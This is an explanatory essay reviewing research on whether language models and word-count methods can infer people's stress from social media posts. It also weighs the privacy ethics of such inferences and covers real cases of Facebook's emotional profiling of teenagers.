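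The workers were unanimous on only 39% of the passages, and their agreement beyond chance was .47 out of 1. One writer described a dog in hospital, a bill the family couldn't pay and an approaching eviction, and only three of five workers called the passage stressed. Someone in that position would probably score high on the PSS, even if they wrote about it calmly.

Word counts do quite well on this benchmark. "I" words made up 9.8% of the text in stressed passages, compared with 6.5% in the others. Turcan and McKeown's best simple model combined three LIWC scores, including one for "I", with numerical representations of the words. It did about as well as BERT, an early language model trained on the same labelled passages.

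Comparing these results with newer ones requires some care, because researchers score Dreaddit in different ways. The F1 score for one label is:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

A program that labels every passage "stress" gets an F1 of about 68% for that label, because it never misses a stressed passage, and 0 for "not stress". Macro-F1 averages the two, which gives the program 34%. Turcan and McKeown reported F1 for the "stress" label only, which was 80.7% for BERT. According to the counts they published, BERT correctly identified 321 stressed passages and 240 others, with 106 false alarms and 48 misses, which gives a macro-F1 of about 78%.

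Two studies from late 2026 tested newer models. *Explainable Emotion and Mental Health Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Belay, Ameer et al., 2026) compared different prompts, or instructions, for five models without giving them labelled examples. *Identifying Effective Strategies in Prompt Evolution for Stress and Emotion Prediction* (Yi, Yi et al., 2026) used programs that revise a prompt automatically. In the study's most successful methods, the model gets feedback on its answers to labelled passages and rewrites its own prompt.

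| System | Labelled passages used | Macro-F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always answers "stress" | none | 34% |
| BERT (Turcan and McKeown) | 2,838, for training | 78% |
| Gemma-3-27B, "think step by step" (Belay and colleagues) | none | 63.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B, prompt about arousal (Belay and colleagues) | none | 76.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, best revised prompt (Yi and colleagues) | 200, for revising the prompt | 67.8% |
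| Qwen3-32B, best revised prompt (Yi and colleagues) | 200, for revising the prompt | 71.8% |

The studies used different samples of passages, so small differences in the table mean little. Still, none of these newer models clearly beat a 2019 model trained on the labels. The newer models are fairly small, and larger ones may do better.

The wording of the prompt made a big difference, more than 13 points for Gemma. One prompt told the model to estimate how aroused the writer was and whether the feeling was positive or negative, and then to look for a threat, obstacle, loss or rejection. Another asked whether the event mattered to the writer, whether it was harmful, who caused it and whether the writer could change it. The second prompt is close to Lazarus's account of stress as an appraisal, but Belay and colleagues found that the first did better on stress, perhaps because the labels record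 how upset a writer sounds to a stranger.

Yi and colleagues found a similar effect in additional tests with the smaller Qwen model. A revised prompt added, among other things, that stress depends on the writer's current emotional state and not on past events. Macro-F1 rose from 66.6% to 79.8% on the 100 passages they used for choosing prompts. But such gains can be partly luck. Of the three prompts they finally selected, the one with the highest initial score fell from 85.0% to 76.0% on new passages, while the one with the lowest rose from 79.0% to 80.0%.

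In the most accurate result, cited by Yi and colleagues, a language model misjudged about 11% of the passages when given a prompt refined with psychologists' guidance. BERT misjudged about 22%. This suggests that a language model with good instructions can judge these passages better than the older methods, although the two tests may have used different passages. Before the prompt was refined, 90% of the language model's errors were false alarms. Yi and colleagues also describe research in which GPT-4 misread the context of a passage, treating a calmly told memory of an anxious job interview as current stress.

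Even a perfect score on Dreaddit would only show that a model's labels match those of most crowd workers. The workers read five sentences from a stranger, and nobody asked the writers how they felt. The passages also come from forums where people discuss difficulties, whereas a typical Facebook history contains far more about everyday topics such as birthdays and football. The dataset has been public for years, so newer models may have been trained on some of the answers.

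### Personality from Facebook posts

The early evidence on people, rather than passages, concerns personality. Peters and Matz (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, studied 1,000 adults who had shared their Facebook statuses and completed a 100-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Neuroticism, a tendency to feel negative emotions, is the trait closest to stress.

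Peters and Matz gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each person's last 200 statuses, 20 at a time, and asked for a rating from 1 to 5 on each trait. The instruction was only four sentences long. They asked three times and averaged the ratings.

The ratings correlated with people's own scores at .27 for GPT-3.5 and .31 for GPT-4, an average of .29. For neuroticism, the correlations were .26 and .29. These are close to the .31 found for stress using word-based topics on Facebook. The language models also had much less text, about 3,400 words per person (200 statuses of 17 words), compared with roughly 29,000 in Guntuku and colleagues' study.

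But the similar figures come from different people and questionnaires, so they don't show that the two methods infer stress equally well. Peters and Matz make a closer comparison with earlier models trained to predict personality from the same source of Facebook data. Those models averaged .37. The language models' main advantage was therefore that they needed no training data, not that they were more accurate.

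Neuroticism is also only a partial substitute for stress. Suppose neuroticism correlates at .6 with PSS scores. If a model's estimate of neuroticism correlates at .29 with the real trait and contains no other information about stress, the estimate will correlate with PSS scores at .29 × .6, or about .17.

Human judges were no better. For 68 of the users, a Facebook friend had filled in a short version of the questionnaire about them. The friends' ratings correlated with the users' own at an average of .30, even though the friends knew them outside Facebook. The sample is very small, but the result suggests that an acquaintance would achieve a correlation of about .3.

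The models also made systematic errors. Women in the sample rated themselves higher than men on neuroticism, but the models' ratings showed no significant difference. The models also rated women as more extraverted, open and conscientious than men, although the questionnaire scores did not show these differences. Using such ratings to compare men with women could lead to the wrong conclusion, even though the correlations within each gender were similar.

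Newer models did not do better on a different group of users. In *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, Marengo and Settanni (2025), who also ran the earlier Italian study of emotion words, gave Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o two years of Facebook posts by 1,214 Italians. The table shows how the two models' combined ratings for the whole period correlated with the users' own scores, alongside the results for GPT-4.

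| Trait | GPT-4, Peters and Matz | Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, Marengo and Settanni |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Openness | .33 | .31 |
| Extraversion | .32 | .27 |
| Agreeableness | .32 | .24 |
| Conscientiousness | .26 | .23 |
| Neuroticism | .29 | .18 |

Part of the drop may come from the questionnaire, because the Italian users answered only ten items, two per trait, and such short scales have more random error. The language was also different.

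The two models' ratings matched each other much more closely than they matched the users' own scores, correlating at .58 for neuroticism and .83 for extraversion. Both models probably relied on the same cues in the posts, such as complaints or captions on party photos, and interpreted them the same way. Comparing one model's ratings with another's is therefore a weak check, because both can be wrong about the same person. Repeating the question to one model has the same problem. In Peters and Matz's study, GPT-4's repeated ratings of neuroticism correlated with each other at .93 but with the users' own scores at only .29.

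### Private messages from 80 teenagers

Perhaps public posts contain too little information. In *Seeing Is Not Knowing*, Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026) tested models on private messages, where people have less reason to keep up appearances. The messages came from Instagram archives donated by 80 teenagers in a US research project on depression and suicide risk. According to the abstract, the 80 had a history of depression or suicidal thoughts and behaviours, although the wider project also enrolled some teenagers at low risk.

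The archives contained 2.41 million messages, about a third written by the teenagers and the rest by the people they were talking to. The teenagers also filled in eight questionnaires about the past month, so the researchers gave the models only messages from those 30 days, far less than the full archives.

Ding and colleagues used ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. This kept the messages inside a secure system instead of sending them to an outside company, but it also meant that the models were not the strongest available. They ranged from 8 billion to 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The researchers used a stronger commercial model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to help classify the models' written reasoning after removing the private content.

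Few teenagers write in the language of a questionnaire, so finding the relevant messages took a separate step. In the most successful method, a model first turned each question into patterns that might appear in a chat. For a question about sleep, one pattern was that someone "went to bed but was still awake at" a certain time. A search program then retrieved up to 24 short matching excerpts, and the model used them to estimate the teenager's average score on the questionnaire. The researchers did this five times and took the median.

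These are the results for that method. "Closeness" is 100% minus the average error, with the error expressed as a percentage of the scale's range. The last column compares the spread of the predictions with the spread of the real scores, where 1 means they are equal.

| Questionnaire | Closeness | *r* with real scores | Variation of predictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Communication about mental health | 82.0% | .38 | .92 |
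| Discrimination | 87.2% | .31 | .95 |
| Negative experiences with peers | 91.6% | .27 | 1.10 |
| Sleep disturbance from social media | 73.9% | .05 | .74 |
| Belonging | 76.1% | .05 | .50 |
| Comparing oneself with others | 83.3% | −.14 | .45 |
| Feeling supported | 69.4% | −.22 | .58 |
| Problematic internet use | 74.0% | −.23 | .55 |

The models did best on questionnaire items about things that can appear in messages, such as insults, racist remarks or conversations with friends about self-harm. Inferring these is similar to recognising a disclosure, and the highest correlation in the table was .38. For feelings and habits that the messages didn't state, the correlations were close to zero or negative.

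These figures are all imprecise because they come from only about 80 people. The true value behind the .38 could plausibly be anywhere from about .2 to .55, and most of the negative correlations could easily be zero. The overall pattern is more reliable, because another method, in which the models first wrote structured notes on each conversation, also produced clearly positive correlations for the same three questionnaires and no others.

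The program also did better on communication about mental health when it searched with chat-like patterns instead of the questionnaire's own wording, with the correlation more than doubling from .18. The same change did not help for feeling supported, where the correlation was −.16 before and −.22 after.

### Close scores in the wrong order

The predictions for comparing oneself with others had a closeness of 83.3%, but their correlation with the real scores was negative. To see how both are possible, suppose four people score 10, 14, 18 and 22 on the PSS, and a model predicts 17, 16, 16 and 15. The average error is 4.5 points on a 40-point scale, so closeness is about 89%. But the most stressed person has the lowest prediction and the least stressed has the highest, so the correlation is −.95.

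This happens because most people score somewhere near the middle of a scale, so a guess near the middle is rarely far off. Anyone who guessed the national average of about 16 for every American would have an average error of about six points and a closeness of about 85%, without reading any posts. But guessing the same score for everyone can't identify who needs help.

The models' predictions had the same weakness. For belonging and for comparing oneself with others, they varied only about half as much as the real scores. For feeling supported, they fell in the correct quarter of the scale only 26% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. A stress estimate that a company advertises as "85% accurate" may therefore be no use for telling which customers are more stressed than others.

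### Supportive messages and feeling supported

Ding and colleagues also examined 204 of the explanations that the models wrote with their predictions. In one, a model described friends offering comfort and practical help as plenty of support, and predicted 3.8 for a teenager whose real score was 0. Another model labelled several supportive exchanges as casual and predicted 0 for someone who had scored 3.2.

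They found similar mistakes on other questionnaires. One model treated affectionate emojis and shared activities as proof of belonging and gave the maximum score of 7 to a teenager who had scored 2. Another found no message saying that social media made the teenager anxious or was hard to give up, so it predicted 0 for problematic use when the actual score was 3.33. People don't usually mention everything they feel in a month of messages, so the absence of a statement is poor evidence that they don't have the feeling.

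Even when events were visible, models made errors if they confused who the events had happened to. One model predicted a score of 3.5 for communication about mental health when the real score was 0, partly because it counted messages in which the teenager had responded to friends' problems.

The explanations for the wrong predictions should be treated with some caution, because a model can write a plausible account that doesn't match how it produced its answer. Belay and colleagues warn against reading such explanations as a record of a model's internal reasoning.

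Ding and colleagues conclude that a better model can't supply a feeling that the messages don't contain. They are right that a supportive message proves only that someone offered support, not that the teenager felt supported, however good the model is. But a model doesn't need proof to predict how the teenager felt. Ding and colleagues suggest that teenagers may receive more supportive messages because they need more help. If so, a model trained on real scores could learn to predict that teenagers who receive more of these messages feel *less* supported. A zero-shot model has no scores to learn this from and tends to predict that they feel more supported.

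Training on PSS scores gives word-count models an advantage, because it lets them use unexpected signs of stress, such as adverbs. Ding and colleagues did not test a trained word-count model on the same teenagers, so their results don't show which method would have done better.

### What the result means for stress

None of the eight questionnaires measured stress. The PSS resembles the ones on which the models failed because it measures how people judge their own lives, so we expect stress to be hard for a language model to infer from messages that describe only events.

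But people do write about stress. Someone who tells a friend "I can't cope with this" has stated an appraisal, and the Facebook results show that posts contain at least some information about PSS scores. Models may therefore infer stress with an accuracy somewhere between their accuracy for talking about mental health and for feeling supported. The participants were teenagers, many at high risk, and the models had one month of private messages. Results could be better or worse with several years of an adult's public posts.

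### Stress scores for people who don't exist

*Natural Language Processing Psychometrics* (De Duro, Franchino and Stella, 2026), a study without human participants, reports a model that accounts for 72.4% of the variance in stress scores. That corresponds to a correlation of about .85, far above the .31 from Facebook topics.

The difference is in how De Duro and colleagues made their data. They generated 2,500 imaginary people, or personas, with random ages, jobs, incomes and personality traits, and in some cases a level of depression, anxiety or stress. They told a language model, Mistral Small, to play each persona, answer the DASS-21 and explain every answer in writing. They then measured the emotions in the explanations and how the words were connected, and trained a separate statistical model to predict the stress score from these measures and the persona's background and personality.

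Inferring stress from these explanations is far easier than inferring it from someone's Facebook page. The explanations are meant to justify the answers, so a text that accompanies a high stress score will normally describe stress, whereas real people post for other reasons. The statistical model also included the personality traits from which Mistral Small had built its answers, and those traits alone accounted for 41.3% of the variance in stress. The model accounted for 72.4% with both the traits and the text measures, and 52.0% with the text measures alone.

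The personas are probably also more consistent than people. A language model playing a neurotic character is likely to sound neurotic in every answer, while a real neurotic person may be having a good week or may prefer to joke about their neuroticism.

De Duro and colleagues checked whether the method worked on other kinds of text. They had Mistral Small write diaries for personas with very low or very high stress, then applied the statistical model to the diaries. The median score was about 35 for the high-stress diaries and about 28 for the low-stress ones. But the paper gives the range of the stress scale as 0 to 20, so these scores must be on some other scale. Researchers often double DASS-21 scores, which would make the maximum 42. Even then, the median for the low-stress diaries would be two thirds of the maximum.

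De Duro and colleagues tested only their depression models, not their stress model, on real people. They used transcripts of speech from 63 patients with depression and 52 people without it. The better model classified 68% of them correctly, compared with the 55% it would have got by labelling everyone depressed. A model can therefore learn something about real people from text by imaginary ones, but it may be much less accurate on real people. De Duro and colleagues describe the method as a tool for auditing and exploration, not a validated measure of people's mental health.

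### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares a frontier model's estimates with people's scores on the PSS or any other stress questionnaire. There is good evidence that language models can judge whether a passage sounds stressed, and some evidence that they can infer personality about as well as a friend can. Neither result shows whether the models infer a person's stress better than word counts do.

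A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could collect PSS answers and posts from several hundred people, then give the posts to both a strong language model and a trained word-count model. They would also need a baseline prediction from age, gender and race, since a language model can often guess these from posts.

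## Why is inferring stress a privacy problem if the posts were already visible?

Leah, a hypothetical Facebook user, has posted to about 200 friends for years, and one of them notices that she has sounded worn out lately. The friend has done nothing wrong, since Leah chose to publish the posts and people draw conclusions about one another all the time. Why should she have more reason to complain if a program infers the same thing from the same posts?

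Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, turns this objection into a general principle, arguing that anyone who has obtained information legitimately may infer whatever they like from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. In one of his examples, Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis. Tom knows that people on dialysis have kidneys that don't work properly, but Smith doesn't, and he wouldn't want Tom to find out. Still, it would be strange to say that Tom violates Smith's privacy because he knows some medicine. Mainz thinks the same is true when a computer draws the conclusion. A data scientist who has heard about his neighbour's pickup truck may use a model trained on public data to infer that the neighbour probably votes Republican.

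Mainz argues that if the original information and every step of the inference are unobjectionable, the result must be too. He adds that if an inference could violate someone's rights, merely having a thought could too, a claim many philosophers reject.

The argument about thoughts works better for Tom than for a company. A company that scores a million users creates records that it can store, copy and sell, which is more than having a thought. Mainz also accepts that acting on a thought can violate rights even when the thought itself doesn't. So even if he is right, an insurer might still wrong Leah by charging her more because of her score. His principle also covers only legitimately obtained information, and he concedes that in practice the information often isn't obtained that way.

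He also assumes that the inference is correct. The conclusion about Smith's kidneys is nearly certain, but one drawn from a stress model with a correlation of .31 is much less certain. If the model ranks Leah in the top fifth for stress, the chance that she belongs there is about one in three, up from one in five without the model. Labeling her "stressed" without giving those odds overstates what the posts show.

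### Disclosed and inferred information

Rumbold and Wilson argue in *Privacy Rights and Public Information* that people keep a right to privacy over private information they made public unintentionally. If Leah writes "I'm so stressed", she discloses her stress. But if she complains about her commute and a program estimates her stress from how often she writes "I", she has disclosed only that she dislikes her commute. On this view, she keeps her right to privacy over the estimate even though she published the posts.

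The state of Smith's kidneys is a difficult case for Rumbold and Wilson, because he revealed it unintentionally too. But they are also concerned with what people do with such information, including spreading it. They could therefore accept Tom knowing about the kidneys and still object if he tells Smith's employer.

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for chatbots, between facts a user states and conclusions a model draws from them using its general knowledge. In the paper's example, Alice asks a chatbot to help her write an email requesting sick leave. From this, a model could infer her role at work, how she gets on with her manager and something about her health, although she has described none of them.

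*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a model can learn about a person from one conversation. The study used 240 profiles from a US health survey and 21 attributes, including age, occupation and level of psychological distress. One language model played each person in a chat about their mental health, and another played the chatbot. The model playing the person was instructed to treat personal information as private. A model that saw only the conversation then guessed the person's attributes, giving up to three answers for each.

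It found enough evidence to guess about nine attributes per conversation, and 76.5% of its first guesses were right. It therefore recovered about 33% of the average profile with its first guesses, or 41% if any of its three guesses could count.

The model's first guess about the level of distress was right 65% of the time, compared with about 33% for random guessing. When all three of its guesses are counted, the model correctly guessed at least one of six sensitive attributes related to mental health in 239 of the 240 conversations. This second result is weaker evidence of the model's ability, because distress is one of the six attributes and has only three possible levels, so three different guesses are certain to include the right one.

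The simulated people also talked about mental health much more than real people do. A person's level of depression came up in 86% of the simulated conversations, but in only 27% of the real counselling transcripts that Wang and colleagues used for comparison. The real transcripts, however, revealed age and sex more often.

The study counts an attribute as "disclosed" whenever the model found evidence for it, even if the person only hinted at it, so it doesn't fully separate disclosure from inference. Still, the model's accuracy suggests that the difference matters. Its first guesses were right 93.5% of the time for marital status, which people tend to state plainly, but only 39.6% of the time for how often someone got social or emotional support. Ding and colleagues' models had similar trouble inferring whether teenagers felt supported. A profile that lists both kinds of attribute side by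 side can make a guess look as reliable as a stated fact.

### How a program differs from a friend

A friend reading Leah's posts mostly goes by what she writes about. A program can detect that 6% of her words are "I", "me" or "my" when 5% is usual, which no ordinary reader would notice. The program may still be no more accurate than a friend. In Peters and Matz's study, Facebook friends judged users' personalities about as well as language models did.

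A program can also combine years of Leah's posts, which she never thought of as a record of her mental state. But the length of the record may not matter much for predicting stress. Guntuku and colleagues' predictions were almost as accurate when based on only the last month of posts, so a rule against looking back several years might do little to prevent such predictions.

Leah can't easily hide these signs, either. She can stop posting "I'm exhausted", but she would also need to know that "I", "really" and "not" are related to stress. If she has written 29,000 words and 5% of them are "I", "me" or "my", she would have to delete about 300 of those 1,450 words to lower the rate to 4%.

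People are also poor at predicting what a model can infer. In *Beyond PII* (2025), participants' accuracy was only modestly above chance, with 8% making accurate estimates for all four questions and 14% for none. They tended to overestimate what a model could infer, so people might hide harmless details while leaving revealing ones in place. Participants were judging texts about other people, and might take more care with their own. But *Beyond PII* concludes that protecting privacy can't depend on users being vigilant, and this seems even more true when the signs of stress are pronouns.

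The most important difference is what the reader can do to Leah. A friend who thinks she is stressed might ring her, while an employer might pass her over for promotion without telling her why. For *The Human in Emotion Recognition on Social Media* (2020), Andalibi and Buss interviewed a woman who said that predicting her emotions didn't particularly bother her in general. It would bother her "a lot" if someone with direct power over her saw the predictions and treated her differently because of them.

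### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains why the recipient matters. It holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting where people share it. A patient expects to tell a doctor about an illness, but doesn't expect the doctor to tell the patient's employer. Nissenbaum's *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* describes these norms with five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information passes from sender to recipient).

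Here is how the theory applies if Leah complains to her Facebook friends about a night shift and a company later sells her employer a stress score based on her posts:

| Parameter | Leah's post | The stress score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sender | Leah | The company |
| Recipient | Her friends | Her employer |
| Subject | Leah | Leah |
| Type of information | A complaint about a night shift | An estimate of her stress |
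| Transmission principle | She chooses to share it with friends | The company sells it without telling her |

The two flows have only their subject in common. Leah's posts were already visible in the first flow, but that doesn't justify the second. The theory also explains why her friend did nothing wrong, since friends normally notice how one another are feeling.

Contextual integrity is harder to apply when the norms are unclear. Anyone can read a public tweet, including an employer, so the change of recipient matters less on Twitter than on Facebook, although a stress score is still a different type of information from a tweet. Norms can also change. If companies score everyone for long enough, people may come to expect it, but that wouldn't make it fair. Nissenbaum presents the theory as a way to evaluate new practices as well as to identify what they disrupt. Breaking an existing norm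 isn't always wrong, because a new flow of information might serve people better than the old one.

### What users accept

Monteiro and colleagues asked 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to rate inferences that the researchers' tool had drawn about them from their own chat histories. Each participant rated twelve, except one who rated eleven, for a total of 215. Participants chose about half of the inferences, and the tool added others that it classified as especially sensitive.

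Participants rated their comfort at 4.0 out of 5 on average and reported more interest than distress. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. One woman saw an inference about how she persevered under strain, based on chats about caregiving and demanding coursework. It brought back memories of her struggles, and she was uncomfortable because she hadn't expected to see it.

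Participants were less comfortable with intrusive inferences that also surprised them. The 12 inferences they found intrusive but unsurprising had an average comfort rating of 3.17, compared with 1.74 for the 23 they found both intrusive and surprising. A stress score based on pronouns could easily fall into the second group, since few people would expect that anyone could calculate it.

Comfort also depended on who would use the inference. It averaged 3.75 for the AI platform, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools that act on the user's behalf. Contextual integrity would predict these differences even though the inference was the same in each case. But the questions also gave each recipient a different purpose, such as improving conversations for the platform and targeting ads for advertisers. Participants may have been reacting to the purpose as much as to the recipient.

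Andalibi and Buss interviewed 13 American social media users who had posted about both good and bad experiences in the past year, and asked them to imagine a platform inferring their emotions. All but four were entirely uncomfortable with the idea. The purpose mattered to some, but others objected regardless, including one who said that "good or bad it's still an invasion of privacy".

The two studies asked about different things, which may explain much of the disagreement. Monteiro and colleagues' participants saw real inferences, many about ordinary interests and goals, drawn from their use of a product they had chosen. Andalibi and Buss asked only about emotions, and in an imagined situation. Neither sample represents the public. Monteiro and colleagues' participants were fairly young and knew a lot about AI, and most of Andalibi and Buss's had been to college.

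In a larger study in *The Neighborhood* (2026), Yu, Símon and Wilson had 262 people use a mock social network for at least five minutes. The researchers explained only afterwards that a language model could build a profile of each person from their activity. They generated 218 profiles, which covered age, gender, region and personality, but not stress. The model was right about gender 78% of the time and about age group 43%. Some participants had entered their region in their profile, so the model didn't always have to infer it.

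Participants who received correct guesses described themselves as "impressed" or "freaked out", among other reactions. Over half of participants (56.7%) said they expected to think more carefully about what they did online. People may not do what they expect to do, so their decisions about the profile are more direct evidence. Refusing a profile would not have disqualified anyone from the study, and 44 people across its two rounds, about one in six, didn't agree to have one. Most people were willing to see what a model could infer about them, at least when researchers asked first and promised not to share the result without permission.

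### When the inference is correct

Guntuku and colleagues (2019) warn that insurers and other organisations with an interest in people's stress may want to infer it automatically. They add that chronic stress can lead to stigma and that few users realise how much others can infer about their health from what they do online. They call for rules on data protection and ownership to stop companies from using the data against users' interests, and for openness about what is inferred and why.

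A correct inference can harm Leah by exposing something she had chosen to keep private. If she has told no one at work that she is struggling, a manager who learns it from a score may stop giving her important projects. Even if the manager means well, Leah has lost the chance to decide whether to tell the manager, and to explain that the cause is a sick parent and not the job.

A correct inference can also reveal when someone is easiest to influence. One of Andalibi and Buss's interviewees worried about companies advertising expensive products to people who were "feeling super vulnerable". Another, who has depression, feared that a platform would detect her interest in depressing articles and show her more of them, making her worse.

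These are fears about what could happen. To time an advert to someone's stress, an advertiser would have to track how that person's stress changes, and the Facebook studies only compared different people. But a score only slightly better than chance might still be profitable, because showing an advert to someone who isn't stressed costs almost nothing. Some posts, such as "I can't cope tonight", also state the stress directly, so the advertiser doesn't need to infer it.

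Insurers can benefit from weak predictions in a similar way. If people with high stress scores cost slightly more to insure on average, an insurer with thousands of customers could profit from using the scores, even though they are wrong about many individuals. Low accuracy therefore doesn't protect users, and mainly means that more of them are overcharged because their scores are wrong.

### When the inference is wrong

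Someone whom a model wrongly flags as stressed has had no secret exposed, but may receive the same treatment as someone who has.

In Monteiro and colleagues' study, participants rated 22 of the 215 inferences as inaccurate and uncomfortable, and 15 as accurate and uncomfortable. The tool treated a detail from a job description one participant had pasted in as a fact about that person. It inferred a habit from something another participant had asked for once. A stress model could make the same kind of error by treating a copied song lyric as a description of the poster's own feelings.

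The participants saw these mistakes because the researchers showed them. Ordinarily, a person may never learn that a score exists. One of Andalibi and Buss's interviewees imagined a machine's guess about their feelings becoming an "emotion of record". People would accept it long after the interviewee's death because they had expressed nothing to contradict it.

Even if Leah finds out about her score, she will struggle to prove it wrong. She can correct a false date of birth with a passport, but no document shows how stressed she is. The obvious evidence is her answers to the PSS, so she would have to disclose how she actually feels to correct a guess about it. A post on the Oxford law faculty's blog (University of Oxford, 2018) describes inferences as the least protected kind of data in data protection law, although they may now pose the greatest privacy and discrimination risks.

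Mistakes may also affect some groups more than others, as the poor performance of depression models for Black users suggests. A score that is too low can do harm too. If a university offers help only to students with high scores, a very stressed student who posts cheerful pictures gets no offer and doesn't know she missed one.

### Posting less

Inference can also harm people before anyone acts on a score. Many of Andalibi and Buss's interviewees said they would post less, write more vaguely or leave if they knew a platform was inferring their emotions. Someone who stops posting about a difficult divorce loses replies from friends who have been through one. Andalibi and Buss point out that this loss would be greatest for marginalised people, who may not find support elsewhere.

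It isn't clear how many would really stop. One interviewee said she had too many friends on Facebook to give it up and was careful about what she posted. The researchers don't claim to have shown that people would do as they said.

The results from the mock social network raise the same issue. Yu and colleagues wanted to make people more aware of profiling, so they count it as a success that over half of participants expected to think more carefully. That caution is useful if it stops someone from revealing their location to strangers, but if it stops them from telling friends that they can't cope, it causes the harm Andalibi and Buss worried about.

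If stressed users became cautious and started writing vaguely, the predictions would also become less reliable, because the model would have been trained on their older, franker posts.

### Which benefits require a named person's score?

There are good reasons to measure stress from posts. Guntuku and colleagues argue that relieving stress early is more efficient than treating the serious conditions that can follow. Posts are also cheap to analyse, can be up to date, and may contain clues to the cause of the stress. Some people who need help will never ask for it or fill in a questionnaire.

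Public-health measurement doesn't require a score for any named person. The Gallup survey that Guntuku and colleagues used involved about 1,000 telephone interviews a day, whereas a model can estimate stress across counties from existing tweets. In their data, counties with higher predicted stress tended to have fewer mental health providers (a correlation of −.39, or −.19 after controlling for socioeconomic differences). If the estimates are good enough, they could help a health department decide where to open a clinic without revealing anything about a particular resident.

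Users seem to care whether results are linked to them. Andalibi and Buss cite a UK survey on emotion recognition in which 30.6% of people were comfortable with it only if it was anonymous, and 8.2% were comfortable even if the results were linked to them. About half were uncomfortable either way, so reporting only group averages wouldn't remove every objection. Guntuku and colleagues suggest measuring stress by occupation or college. An average reveals little about any one student among thousands, but in a team of five it could easily identify the person who is struggling.

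Early support may need a score for an individual, but only that individual has to see it. Guntuku and colleagues propose giving people feedback about their own social media use to help them manage stress. If Leah asks for this and nobody else can see the result, she gets the benefit without the risk from her employer. The ten-question PSS would measure her stress better, so using her posts mainly saves her from having to keep filling it in.

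Helping people who don't ask is different, because someone else has to know whom to contact. Rumbold and Wilson begin with Samaritans Radar, a 2014 app from a suicide-prevention charity that looked for signs of distress in public tweets and alerted users who followed the writer. A person considering suicide may be unable to ask for help, and a friend who receives an alert might save their life. But the person hasn't chosen who gets the alert, and a follower could be a bully or a former partner.

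Roemmich and Andalibi (2021) argue in *Data Subjects’ Conceptualizations of and Attitudes Toward Automatic Emotion Recognition-Enabled Wellbeing Interventions* that companies offering wellbeing support based on emotion recognition would at least need to put protections for individuals in place first if they want people to trust it. That seems right even for a service intended to save lives, since people who don't trust it may stop posting the messages it depends on.

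The argument for naming people is much weaker when the aim is to relieve ordinary stress. Someone with a high PSS score may be having a bad month and can usually decide whether they want help. A university that can afford to offer every student a stress-management course doesn't need to score any of them.

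## Who has used emotional inferences from posts, and with what effect?

Leah's employer and the company that sells her stress score are invented, but real organisations have inferred people's emotions from their posts. Facebook did so in an experiment and to find users at risk of suicide. A British charity analysed Twitter posts this way for nine days. The most disputed case is in advertising, where a leaked document suggested that Facebook was telling a bank about teenagers' moods.

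### The leaked document of 2017

On 1 May 2017, *The Australian* reported on a confidential 23-page document that two Facebook executives had prepared for one of Australia's four largest banks. Gizmodo's *Facebook Handed Over Data on ‘Insecure’ and ‘Overwhelmed’ Teenagers to Advertisers* quotes the main passage. By monitoring posts, pictures, interactions and internet activity in real time, Facebook could reportedly work out when young people felt "stressed", "defeated", "overwhelmed", "anxious", "useless" or a "failure". The data covered 1.9 million high-school students with an average age of 16, 1.5 million older students and 3 million young workers.

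According to a commentary in The Conversation, the analysis showed that young people expressed "anticipatory emotions" early in the week and "reflective emotions" at the weekend. The researchers also looked at when users were trying to lose weight or felt confident about their bodies.

Facebook told *The Australian* that it was investigating a "process failure" and would take disciplinary steps where appropriate. In a public statement, *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* (2017), the company called the article's premise misleading and said it offered no tools for targeting people by emotional state. It said an Australian researcher had analyzed anonymous, aggregated data to help marketers understand how people express themselves, and that nobody had used the analysis to target ads. It admitted that the research had skipped the company's usual review. A spokesman told Pells that he knew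 of no similar studies in the UK (*Facebook research targeted insecure youth, leaked documents show*, 2017).

The document and the denial could both be accurate, because recognising moods is different from choosing ads by them. But advertisers can also use averages. If a bank learned that young people tend to feel anxious on Mondays, it could advertise loans to all of them on Mondays without Facebook identifying anyone as anxious. In a letter published by the Center for Digital Democracy, advocacy groups argued that Facebook's statement didn't resolve their concerns about the analysis itself, which Facebook had carried out without users' knowledge.

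It is also unclear whether Facebook could do what the document described. People preparing a presentation for a client have reason to exaggerate, and Facebook published no test of its accuracy. The company had far more information than Guntuku and colleagues did, including pictures and activity on other sites, so it may have done better than their correlation of .31. But detecting that a particular 16-year-old feels like a failure this evening is much harder than describing the average mood of 1.9 million students.

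### Testimony and internal messages

In April 2025, Sarah Wynn-Williams, Facebook's director of global public policy from 2011 until the company fired her in 2017, told a US Senate subcommittee that Facebook did target teenagers based on their emotions. She had just published a book about her time there. According to Tech Policy Press's transcript, she said Facebook could identify when users aged 13 to 17 felt worthless or helpless, and told advertisers that this was a good time to show them an ad. She gave the example of a 13-year-old girl deleting a selfie, which was a chance to sell her a beauty product. When a senator asked whether Facebook had stopped, she answered, "Not to my knowledge", though she had left more than seven years earlier.

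She went further in written answers to the senators, *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2025), describing "emotional targeting" as widespread throughout her years at the company. She said it drew on deleted posts, private conversations and information bought from data brokers. She cited 2016 marketing research on how brands could appeal to the emotions of Australians and New Zealanders, and a patent application for inferring personality, including emotional stability, from what people write on a social network.

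Neither document shows that Facebook did what she described. Companies patent many things they never build. Emotional stability is also a lasting trait, whereas an ad timed to a deleted selfie depends on a passing state. Advertisers have always tried to appeal to emotions, which they can do without knowing how any particular customer feels.

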